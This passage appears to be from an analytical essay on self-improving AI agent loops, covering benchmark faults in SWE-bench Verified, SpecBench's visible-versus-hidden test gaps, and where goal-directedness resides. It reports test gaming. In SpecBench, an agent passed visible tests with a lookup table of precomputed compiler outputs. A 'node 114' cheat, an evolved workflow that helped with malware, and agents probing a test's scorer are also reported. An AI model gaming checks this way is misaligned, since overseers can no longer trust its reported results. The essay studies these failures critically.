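### What further testing can fix

Staged evaluation reduces the inflation by testing promising versions on more tasks. If the lucky version with 66% attempts another 140 tasks, it should pass about half of them, and its score over all 200 falls to about 55%. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes a later system that tests its two best agents on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, where the lucky version would score about 52%. But the same system used only 10 tasks for its Polyglot search, and the score of an agent with a true pass rate of 50% then has a standard deviation of about 16 points.

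On a held-out test, the lucky version's score should fall back to 50% on average, as long as nobody has used the held-out tasks to choose between versions. AIDE²'s outer loop chose rewrites by their held-out scores, so the final agent's score is probably a little too high.

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, separate three ways in which a reused benchmark leads a loop to promote a version that is no better:

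- The loop picks the best of several candidates in a round, which favours lucky ones.
- It runs many rounds, so some test will eventually give a wrong answer.
- It writes later candidates in response to earlier results on the same tasks, so the candidates come to fit those tasks.

Standard statistical corrections handle the first two but assume that the candidates don't depend on the test data. The system that Sun and colleagues propose, REUSE, limits this dependence by telling the proposing model only which candidate it promoted, if any. The model never sees a score on the evaluation set. REUSE then counts the histories of decisions that could have led to the present round. With K candidates per round and p promotions in the first t − 1 rounds, there are

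(t − 1 choose p) × Kᵖ

of them. It divides a fixed allowance for error among all the comparisons that these histories could produce, so the required evidence gets stronger as the search goes on.

In their experiment, a language model proposed changes to a program that classifies forest cover, with up to eight candidates in each of 200 rounds. Up to 20.7% of promotions were false under the other promotion rules, which included one modelled on the DGM's parent selection. REUSE produced no false promotions, and its final program's true performance was within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternatives.

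Those evaluation sets had 2,000 or 10,000 examples. Agent benchmarks are usually much smaller, so under the same guarantee only large gains can be reliably detected. Suppose there is one candidate per round, the allowance for error is 5%, and the old and new versions get different results on 30% of tasks. Sun and colleagues' formula then puts the smallest true gain that can be reliably detected on a 500-task benchmark at about 8 points in the first round and about 22 in round 80, after seven promotions. Most of the DGM's useful edits probably produced smaller gains than that.

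All these methods show that a version is better at the kind of task the benchmark contains, as the benchmark scores it. A transfer test can show more, because a second benchmark may not share the first one's faults. The agent that the DGM evolved on SWE-bench passed such a test on Polyglot.

Shared faults can still deceive everyone. In the model by Chen and colleagues, the scorer has a systematic bias, such as a taste for long answers, and the coefficient λ says how much of that bias the later audit shares. On average, the audit then misstates the gain by

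λ × (bias in favour of the final version − bias in favour of the first).

If the bias raises the final version's score by 10 points more than the first version's, an audit with λ = 0.8 overstates the gain by 8 points, no matter how many new tasks it uses.

Many studies don't even remove the noise. In a human-coded random sample of papers on recursive self-improvement, Chen and colleagues found that 45% reported an evaluation on tasks that weren't used for selection, and 14% checked the results of two or more complete reruns. In their larger count of 90 studies, the figures were 60% and 22%, but that count relies mostly on AI-assisted coding, which proved less accurate.

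### SWE-bench Verified kept its faults

Zhang and colleagues chose SWE-bench Verified for the DGM to avoid wasting computation on unsolvable tasks. *Group-Evolving Agents* likewise describes every task in the benchmark as confirmed solvable. This description had some basis, since OpenAI built the benchmark in 2024 by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and then keeping 500.

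OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second look. In February 2026 the company audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each one. At least 59.4% of them, or 82 problems, had serious faults in their tests or descriptions:

| Fault | Share of the 138 | Example |
|---|---|---|
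| Narrow tests, which insist on one way of writing the solution | 35.5% | The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem never mentions |
| Wide tests, which check for things the problem didn't ask for | 18.8% | The problem describes one bug in a maths function, and the tests cover three |
| Other faults | 5.1% | |

OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems and found 82 of them (59.4%) faulty. It picked problems that models often failed, so the 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty problems make up 16% of the 500, but the audit didn't cover the other 362.

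A faulty problem that every version fails does little harm to a loop, because it lowers all the scores equally and doesn't change the ranking. If only some versions pass, it can distort the ranking. An agent that habitually repairs neighbouring bugs nobody mentioned will do better on tests that are too wide, and an agent that guesses the original programmers' naming will do better on tests that are too narrow. A loop that selects on these tests will favour both habits in every generation, although a user might find the unrequested repairs alarming. Nobody seems to have checked whether the DGM's agents acquired these habits.

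OpenAI also found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce details of some problems or their official solutions, presumably from training. One model working on a Django task recalled a parameter from the release notes. The tests required that parameter, but the problem didn't mention it. In a loop with frozen weights, every version of the agent uses a model that has memorised the same material, so contamination raises the first score as well as the last. But an edit that happens to make the model recall more of that material would look like better engineering.

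The DGM's main result probably still holds despite all this, because its agents' scores left many sound problems unsolved. Results from loops that start near the top of the scale are more doubtful. If nobody could pass the 82 faulty problems by honest work, a perfect engineer would score about 84%, and a loop could score higher only by guessing or remembering answers. The best published score was already 80.9% when OpenAI wrote.

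OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. It later audited that benchmark too and, according to the news site NeuronFeed, found faults that break about 30% of its 731 public tasks. ELITE and the DGM had both scored above 85% on a 60-task subset. If the subset was typical, about 18 of its tasks were faulty, yet the agents failed only eight or nine. Either the subset was cleaner than the rest, or the agents passed some tests that a correct solution might have failed.

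### SpecBench: programs that pass their tests and don't work

The SWE-bench audit mostly found tests that were too strict. Tests can also be too easy to pass, and can have both faults at once. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) at Weco AI, the company behind AIDE², measured how far coding agents can pass visible tests without meeting the specification.

SpecBench has 30 tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agent gets a written specification and a set of visible tests, each of which checks one feature. Hidden tests then check the features in combination. For a database, the visible tests might try joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, and a hidden test would do all three in one query. The specification already requires the combinations, and a reference program passes both sets. The measure is

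gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones, especially on large projects. The 90th-percentile gap between visible and hidden pass rates grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in code size. Gaps reached 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on some tasks over 25,000. Size explains only part of the variation (R² = 0.21). Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none had a gap of zero.

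The fake compiler came from one of these runs. Asked to write a compiler for the C language, an agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, saved the outputs in a 2,900-line table and looked up the answers. The same search had earlier produced a real compiler:

| Program | Visible tests | Hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Real compiler, 7,900 lines | 53% | 43% |
| Lookup table | 97% | 0% |

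The search kept the version with the highest visible score, which was the table. The fixed score did correct the loop, in the sense that it led the search to reject a lower-scoring candidate, but that candidate was the one that worked.

Deliberate cheating of this kind was rare. More often, an agent wrote each feature as a separate piece that couldn't share information with the others. One database built this way passed all its visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden results reward hacking, which seems too strong for these cases, since an honest programmer who ran out of time might leave a similar program. But the search would reward cheating and unfinished work in the same way, so the size of the gap matters more than its label for understanding where selection leads.

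More search didn't reliably close the gap, and in several settings the worst cases got worse with more steps. SpecBench's searches rewrite a program but not the agent that writes it, so they are not self-improvement, though they use the same selection step as self-improvement loops.

### A true score that falls while every rule holds

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that the true score can fall even without cheating or a rewritten goal, whereas the SpecBench results could be blamed on a shortcut.

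The paper studies gates, which are automatic procedures that accept or reject each update. Its opening theorem covers any gate that always reaches a verdict. One can write a program that runs the gate on the program's own code, then fails if the gate accepts it and works if the gate rejects it. Either verdict is wrong, so no such gate can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. This construction does not work under a time limit, because the program would have to run the entire gate and could not finish in time. When the number of proposals is also limited, a gate can try them all and reliably find one that raises the timed score, if one exists.

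The drift result takes place inside those limits. Suppose there are six tasks. The measured score counts correct answers that arrive before a timeout, and the true score counts correct answers whenever they arrive. Each update makes one slow answer fast and gives up another slow answer completely:

| Version | Correct in time | Correct but late | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
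| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each update meets the gate's criterion, so the gate accepts it. With 2k tasks, the measured score rises from 0 to k while the true score falls from 2k to k, so the agent gets steadily worse at what its designers wanted. All three parts of the claim about lasting goals still hold: the evaluator persists, it decides which updates get through, and it would reject any update that lowered the measured score.

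The proof shows only that this can happen, not that it tends to. It assumes that somebody proposes exactly these updates. An update that made one answer fast and left the other five alone would get the same measured score and lose nothing, and the gate would also accept it. The drift becomes likely only if speed and correctness compete, for instance if agents skip their own checks to meet the timeout. The result also depends on late answers having value. A late answer is worthless to a robot that has to catch a falling cup, so the timed score is the true one for that task.

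The loss in this example is easy to detect. A test with a longer timeout would reveal the late answers each version had given up, so Moser and colleagues suggest keeping the short timeout for routine rounds and occasionally running the longer test.

### Would varied or refreshed tests be enough?

Fixing the evaluator prevents some failures. Agents can't lower the pass mark, and a change in the criterion can't raise the score, as it could in a loop that replaces its evaluators, such as the Red Queen Gödel Machine.

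A fixed score makes other failures worse for the same reason that it makes selection effective. In Promptbreeder, a small but constant advantage could spread through the population, while luck mostly cancelled out. A fault in the test is also constant, so any advantage it gives can spread in the same way.

Suppose a habit makes an agent 1 point worse at its real job but gains it 5 points on any test with a particular fault. On a fixed test with that fault, the habit raises the score by 4 points, so selection favours it as it would a real improvement. If the loop instead rotates among ten tests, only one of which has the fault, the habit gains half a point on average and loses one, so selection works against it. This is the best argument for varying and refreshing evaluations, and I think it is a good one, though limited. New tasks also deal with noise and memorised answers.

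Rotating among ten tests doesn't help if all ten share a fault, and tests written by similar people in similar ways often do. OpenAI found serious problems in the original SWE-bench, in SWE-bench Verified, which was meant to repair it, and in SWE-bench Pro, the recommended successor to Verified. Rotation also wouldn't protect a trait that no test measures, such as the security of code.

Adding harder tests has mixed effects as well. Zhao and colleagues gave agents visible tests that combined features and kept the hidden tests the same. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task and barely moved on several others. On the C compiler it grew by 25 points, apparently because the agent struggled to satisfy more tests with conflicting demands on the same code. The harder tests helped where the agent could already do the work but the earlier tests hadn't required it.

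Refreshing a test also takes people who can tell a good test from a bad one. OpenAI needed several rounds of expert review to find the faults in SWE-bench Verified, including some missed by the three engineers who first approved each problem. A loop that produces a new version every hour would move on long before such a review finished. The occasional longer test that Moser and colleagues propose takes less work, but it catches only losses that a longer timeout reveals, and they leave open how fast the true score could fall if the proposing model adapted to the schedule.

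## Where the goal-directedness resides: evaluator, model, loop or designers

If people have to keep repairing a test, a lasting goal seems unlikely to reside in it. The engineers who found faults in SWE-bench Verified judged its tests against their own idea of what the benchmark was meant to measure. The goal may therefore reside in people like them, and the evaluator may be only a tool they use. Or the goal may reside in the foundation model, which does the reasoning, or in the whole loop, since no part achieves much alone.

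These answers conflict less than they seem to, because asking where a goal resides can mean asking what sets the goal or what pursues it. A thermostat's dial, for example, sets the target temperature but doesn't heat the room. The best argument for the evaluator is that changing it changes where the loop ends up, which suggests that it sets the goal. The objection is that an evaluator only returns a number, so it doesn't pursue anything.

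### Selection and control

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) distinguishes two activities that people call "optimisation". A selection process builds a candidate, gets feedback on how good it is, and tries again. A bad candidate does little harm, because only the final choice matters. A control process follows a single path. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which has to steer by its sensors as it flies and can't make a thousand flights and keep the best one. Every decision matters, partly because it changes what the missile can do next.

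An improvement loop is a selection process whose candidates are agents. While repairing a program, an agent is mostly a controller, because each command it runs changes the files it must work with next.

Each kind of process often contains the other. A chess program controls the course of a real game by searching through possible moves. A search, in turn, needs a way to choose what to evaluate next. Demski counts this choice as control, because each evaluation uses computing power that the search can't get back. In the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), the rule for choosing parents and the agent that writes the next edit together determine what is evaluated next.

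A loop depends more on control when evaluation is expensive. If evaluations were free, it could test every program up to some length and keep the best. If it could afford none, it would have to write one good program without testing it. The DGM is closer to the second extreme, with 80 iterations in a run that cost about $22,000. Random changes to its code would almost certainly have achieved nothing in 80 attempts. This is the best argument for locating the goal-directedness in the foundation model, which writes the changes and so supplies most of the loop's competence.

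A rough calculation makes the same point. Weco AI's loop proposed 99 rewrites of its research agent and accepted seven. There are about 15 billion ways to choose seven items from 99, so the list of accepted rewrites carries about

log₂(1.49 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 34 bits

of information, roughly as much as seven random letters. The code in those rewrites contained far more, and nearly all of it must have come from the language model and from whatever the model read.

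But a part of the loop can strongly affect what the loop does while supplying very little information. In STOP, one line of the seed determined whether the loop looked for better solutions or worse ones, a choice that amounts to a single bit.

### What selection favours and what the agent pursues

Selection can produce a system that pursues its own goal, which may differ from the goal that governed the selection. According to the essay *Optimisation*, this is the main idea of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. In a passage that Demski quotes, they reserve the word "optimizer" for a system that searches internally for options that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle only because people optimised its shape, so it isn't an optimizer in this sense.

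Some products of improvement loops are optimized for an objective but pursue none themselves. Promptbreeder's winning prompt, "SOLUTION", was selected for producing correct answers, but it contains no aim. A DGM agent that runs tests and tries different fixes is closer to an optimizer, but the objective in its prompt is to resolve the issue it was given, not to score well or have many descendants. In Hyperagents, one meta agent wrote a target accuracy into its memory, so its own objective nearly matched the one the loop selected for.

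The two objectives can look close together or far apart, depending on how one describes the selection. *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue about evolution and AI training, has a pessimist argue that evolution selected humans only for genetic fitness, which isn't among their motives. The optimist replies that by this standard a farmer who breeds cows for milk is also selecting only for fitness, since the cows that reproduce are by definition the fit ones. If we describe evolution the way we describe the farmer's breeding, it selected humans to mate, hunt, find allies and avoid disease, and people do care about such things.

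We can also describe what the DGM selects for in two ways. One is a number, which none of its agents seems to pursue. The other is repairs to Python projects that pass hidden tests, and its agents pursue something very similar.

A better description doesn't always close the gap. In the pessimist's other example, a farmer selects the hens that lay the most eggs in a shared coop and ends up with aggressive hens that make their neighbours lay fewer. Without realising it, the farmer selected hens for laying more than their neighbours, and bullying was one way to do that. Node 114 similarly scored well on honest tool use in a way nobody had in mind.

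Agents with different motives also get the same score if they behave the same way. One agent might try to help its user, another might try to get a high score, and a third might have no aim beyond a habit of running tests before it submits anything. If all three solve the same 40 of 60 tasks, the selection rule treats them alike. They would behave differently only in a situation where their motives called for different actions, for example if they found a file containing the answers.

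Hubinger and colleagues considered systems whose weights change during training. In a loop with frozen weights, a new objective can enter only through the scaffold. People can read the scaffold, which makes the objective easier to find, but it can still be hard to spot. For example, AFlow's evolved workflow looked harmless but complied with far more requests for malware.

### When a score shapes an agent without becoming its aim

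Even if selection on a score produces an agent with aims, raising the score need not be one of them. Alex Turner makes this argument about reinforcement learning in *Reward is not the optimization target*. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights so that behaviour that led to reward becomes more likely. If developers reward a robot for picking up rubbish, training strengthens whatever in the model recognises rubbish, goes to it and puts it away. Turner concludes that the trained agent will not primarily value its reward signal, and that reward is not a utility function, which would measure how good outcomes are relative to each other.

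Critics answer that some agents do plan by predicting their reward, and for those it is reasonable to call reward the target. Both sides are mostly thinking of changes to a model's weights, so their arguments apply only partly to loops that change just the scaffold.

Turner's claim about utility functions carries over least well. In an improvement loop, the score doesn't change the model. The selection rule uses it to compare versions of the agent, treating 0.6 as better than 0.5. For the loop as a whole, the score therefore works much more like a utility function than reward does for Turner's agents. The match isn't perfect, since the DGM sometimes deliberately picks low scorers as parents.

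His claim about what the agent values carries over better, but whether it holds depends on what the agent reads. A DGM agent working on a Django issue need not care about its score, just as the robot need not care about reward. The meta agent in ADAS, however, reads the scores along with an instruction to maximise them. To the extent that the meta agent, GPT-4, follows that instruction, it aims to maximise the score from the first round, before the loop has selected anything.

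### The model limits what the loop can select

A related debate concerns "wrapper-minds", hypothetical AI systems that use all their abilities to pursue one fixed goal. One side argues that if training rewards a goal in enough varied and difficult situations, it should produce something close to a wrapper-mind with that goal. The other replies that training can only reinforce what the agent does, so the agent's choices help determine what it becomes.

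Suppose, for example, that a chess program has learned to protect its king and is then rewarded only for marching the king into the enemy's pawns. The program never makes that move, so training has nothing to reinforce. The first side can fairly reply that the program doesn't get better at anything else either. Its old habits block the new goal but don't turn into a rival goal that grows stronger.

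This point applies at least as strongly to a loop with frozen weights. The evaluator can choose only among changes the language model writes. If the model writes a particular useful edit in 1% of its proposals, 80 independent proposals have about a 55% chance of including it at least once (1 − 0.99⁸⁰). At 0.1%, the chance is about 8%.

Training could in principle weaken the chess program's habit, for instance by forcing it to try random moves. An improvement loop can change the instructions around a frozen model, but any habit those instructions can't override remains in every generation. The foundation model therefore meets the first part of the claim about lasting goals as well as the evaluator does, because it persists for the whole run. It also influences the direction of the search. When Hyperagents could rewrite its rule for choosing parents, the model replaced random choice with a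 preference for high scorers in every run.

The DGM without an archive is the best evidence against locating the goal in the model. It kept the same model but didn't select by score, and it barely improved. If the model's tendencies had been enough to direct the loop, this version should have improved much more, although losing the archive may also have limited it. ELITE is evidence for locating the goal in the model, since it improved by 25 points with no scores to guide it. How far a model can direct a loop by itself apparently depends on how the loop uses it.

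The model's tendencies come from earlier training, first to predict text and then usually against human ratings or automatic tests. Saying that the goal lies in the model therefore partly means that it lies in the evaluators used before the loop began. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in August 2026 that agents in a security test had seemed driven mainly by interest in how the test's scorer worked.

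The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* argues that if pretraining on human text supplies most of the search and reinforcement learning only adds some steering, the result should be less dangerous than a system whose abilities all came from pursuing a reward. A loop that contributes a few dozen bits of selection to a frozen model fits this picture well. But the argument is reassuring only to the extent that the frozen model can be trusted, and the pessimist replies that such models seem to behave well because training optimised them to seem good to people.

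### A causal definition of an agent

The comparison so far has been loose about which part of the system pursues which goal. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent more precisely, as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects.

One of their examples is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time it slips in the opposite direction. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise. The mouse's chances of getting it are

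- going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
- going left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

so it goes right. If the experimenters move the cheese to the left 90% of the time, the two figures swap, and a mouse that learns of the change will start going left. A rock that happens to block a pipe is different. It may be exactly the right size, but it wouldn't adapt to a wider pipe, so it isn't an agent.

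Kenton and colleagues distinguish between changing the rule that places the cheese, which the mouse can discover over many trials, and moving the cheese once after the mouse has settled on a policy. Only the first change can show that the policy adapts, because the mouse has a chance to learn about it.

Similar experiments can separate what an agent wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop caring how slippery the ice was, which shows that it wanted to be in a particular position only as a means to the cheese.

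By this definition, a thermostat alone is not an agent. If somebody rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat keeps working as before. The thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room. Kenton and colleagues say the same of reinforcement learning. The training process is an agent, but the frozen policy it produces generally isn't. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. This is close to the claim about outer evaluators, but they credit the whole process, not just the evaluator inside it.

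### The running loop, a stored version and a deployed agent

The invented quiz example applies the definition to a self-improving system whose evaluator counts correct answers. Someone then changes either the test or the task.

| System | The test now favours short answers | The task changes |
|---|---|---|
| The running loop | Later versions give shorter answers | Later versions adapt to the new task |
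| One stored version | It answers as before | It attempts the new task |
| A deployed agent with no evaluator | There is no test to change | It attempts the new task |

The running loop is an agent by this definition, and it pursues the score. The experiment is half of the replacement test, so the evidence has the same gaps.

The definition also excludes some loops. The DGM without an archive recorded scores but didn't use them to choose a parent, so a different test could have affected the loop only through the diagnosis step. The loop may still have pursued a goal, but under this definition there is little reason to say that the goal was the score.

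Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies agents and their objectives under certain assumptions, including that every agent makes the best possible choice. No real improvement loop does this, because a noisy test or an unlucky series of edits can leave it with a mediocre agent. A loop that fails to respond to a new test might therefore still be an agent, but one that got stuck. The procedure is more useful here for choosing which experiments to run than for guaranteeing the answer.

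A stored version is harder to classify. If the test changes, the loop may rank the version lower, but the version's answers stay the same, so it is not an agent with respect to the score. Unlike the thermostat, however, it can detect that something is wrong. If its command for editing files stops working, it will probably read the error message and try another way.

Whether this counts as adapting its policy depends on what the policy is. If the policy is the full mapping from everything the agent might read to everything it might do, frozen weights and code fix it completely. If the first hour of a session counts as learning and only later commands count as decisions, the policy does change. Kenton and colleagues accept that their verdicts depend on which variables one includes. A stored version can reasonably count as an agent with respect to the bug it is fixing but not with respect to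 the score that kept it in the archive.

A yes-or-no definition may also be too blunt for such cases. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain utility than by assuming that it chooses at random. For a choice between two options that gets the better one with probability p, the measure is

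p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) + ln 2.

A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores about 0.19, and one that always does scores 0.69. An evolved paper reviewer from Hyperagents that gets 71% of its verdicts right would score only about 0.09 per paper. So a stored version can be somewhat goal-directed towards its test even if it would never adapt to a new test.

The measure ignores the direction of the goal. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this and describe a version of the measure that is negative for a system that does worse than chance. The direction must also be specified for an improvement loop, since the evaluator doesn't determine whether the selection rule favours high or low scores.

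They also prove that a system has no goal-directedness towards a utility it cannot affect. Suppose a company evolves a coding agent on a benchmark, then takes it out of the loop and gives it to its programmers to use. No evaluator scores the agent's work any more, so by this measure its goal-directedness towards the score drops to zero, although its code and model have not changed.

The deployed agent pursues whatever task its user gives it, such as making a web page load faster or making it easier to read. It adopts that task as its goal because the model was trained to follow instructions. The claim that the lasting goal lies in the outer evaluator is therefore false of the deployed agent, even if it was true of the loop that made it.

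The old evaluator still affects how the agent behaves. An agent that evolved under tests with unstated requirements may keep fixing bugs that nobody mentioned, and one that never lost points for helping with malware may keep helping with it. The evaluator explains these habits much as the conditions our ancestors lived in explain why people like sugar. But changing the benchmark now would not change the agent unless the company restarts the loop. If the company does restart it and scores new versions by its programmers' ratings, the programmers become part of the evaluator.

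### The people who choose the evaluator

We can also count the designers as part of the system, as Kenton and colleagues do with the thermostat. In the example of the invented company, the loop gives higher scores to shorter replies. If short replies start to annoy customers, the loop alone doesn't respond, because the score doesn't depend on customers' reactions. If somebody at the company reads the complaints and changes the test, the loop and its designers together do respond. This wider system therefore pursues customer satisfaction, even though the loop alone pursues only brevity.

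Kenton and colleagues analyse a real design for a recommender system in which an aim enters in a similar way. The system chooses content based on how many clicks a model of the user predicts. The designers hoped that relying on predictions would remove the system's incentive to influence people's opinions. But if the developers build the user model from past clicks, a change in how people react to content changes the predictions, and therefore the recommendations. So one can't tell what a system responds to without knowing how people made its evaluator, which here is the user model.

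For improvement loops, the best evidence that goal-directedness resides partly in the designers is how often they step in. People had to repair the evaluators and other fixed parts of Wang's kitchen robot 113 times, and people recognised node 114 as a cheat. In both cases, the intended aim had an effect only because someone compared the results with it.

The same cases show the weakness of this answer, because between repairs the loop follows the score, whatever the designers want. OpenAI published its audit of SWE-bench Verified in 2026, after the DGM's runs were over, so the audit couldn't correct them. The designers also belong to different groups with different aims. OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified to measure models, the DGM team used it to show that agents can improve themselves, and a programmer who uses such an agent mostly wants working code.

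Philosophers have debated how much the selector's intentions matter when AI systems compete. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich respond to Dan Hendrycks's argument that natural selection will make advanced AI systems selfish and hungry for power. They accept that competing AI systems may meet the minimal conditions for natural selection (variation, heredity and differences in reproductive success). Dog breeding also meets these conditions but has produced many meek and obedient dogs, because what selection favours depends on whether it is blind or guided.

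Intelligence can guide an evolutionary process by producing the variants or by choosing among them. Boudry and Friederich think the choosing matters more, because even random variants will come to suit whoever selects them. In an improvement loop, the foundation model mostly produces the variants, and the evaluator and selection rule choose among them on the designers' behalf. If Boudry and Friederich are right, the designers influence the loop's direction more than the model does.

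But breeders don't always know what they are selecting for. Boudry and Friederich recall that Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which breeders work towards a trait deliberately, from unconscious selection, in which they change a breed merely by favouring certain animals. A loop with a faulty evaluator falls between the two. Wang's team deliberately selected for objects within the robot's reach, but the criterion they set also selected, unintentionally, for objects on the surface of an imaginary sphere.

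Boudry and Friederich's criterion for domestication is that people control reproduction, and animals that regain control of it "go feral". They judge that AI systems are still domesticated, since people decide which ones to develop and release. Self-improving agents fit this description less well. In the DGM, a rule written by people picks the parents. In the Hyperagents experiment with an editable parent rule, the newest agent's code chose the parents, which is a small step towards going feral. People still controlled the evaluator, the sandbox and the length of the run.

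Even a system that had completely escaped human control might not evolve blindly. Boudry and Friederich think an AI system with foresight could plan its own evolution and use explicit criteria to choose which features to keep. The goal would then lie inside the system, as it does in Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, and the outer evaluator would be at most one source of evidence among others. Today's loops are far from this, since most can't choose their own tests.

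### Levels within levels

The last candidate is the whole loop. It fits the causal definition best, because only the loop adapts when the test changes. But the loop has no obvious boundary. It might include the people who repair the evaluator, or the customers whose complaints prompt the repair, and each addition changes what the system appears to pursue.

*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* suggests viewing such nested systems as a fast inner process trained and constrained by a slow outer one, such as bankruptcy or death. The inner process learns efficiently but may learn the wrong thing. The outer process is wasteful, but it measures real outcomes. For example, a company whose agents do well on a benchmark but annoy customers can keep improving its scores for some time, but it will eventually lose business.

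Where the goal-directedness resides can depend on how detailed the description of the system is. In an actor-critic system, a type of reinforcement learning, a critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and an actor learns to choose the actions that the critic scores highly. Kenton and colleagues show that a detailed causal model of this system contains two agents with different objectives. The actor's objective is a high score from the critic, and the critic's is accurate prediction. A simpler model that leaves out the critic is also correct, and it contains a single agent whose objective is reward.

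The Red Queen Gödel Machine has a similar structure, with writers that pursue a reviewer's approval, but one can't describe the whole system as pursuing good papers without mentioning the reviewers. A critic learns from the reward that the actor's actions bring, which connects the actor to real results. The reviewers, however, are anchored to human-written papers, which doesn't connect them in this way to the quality of what the writers produce.
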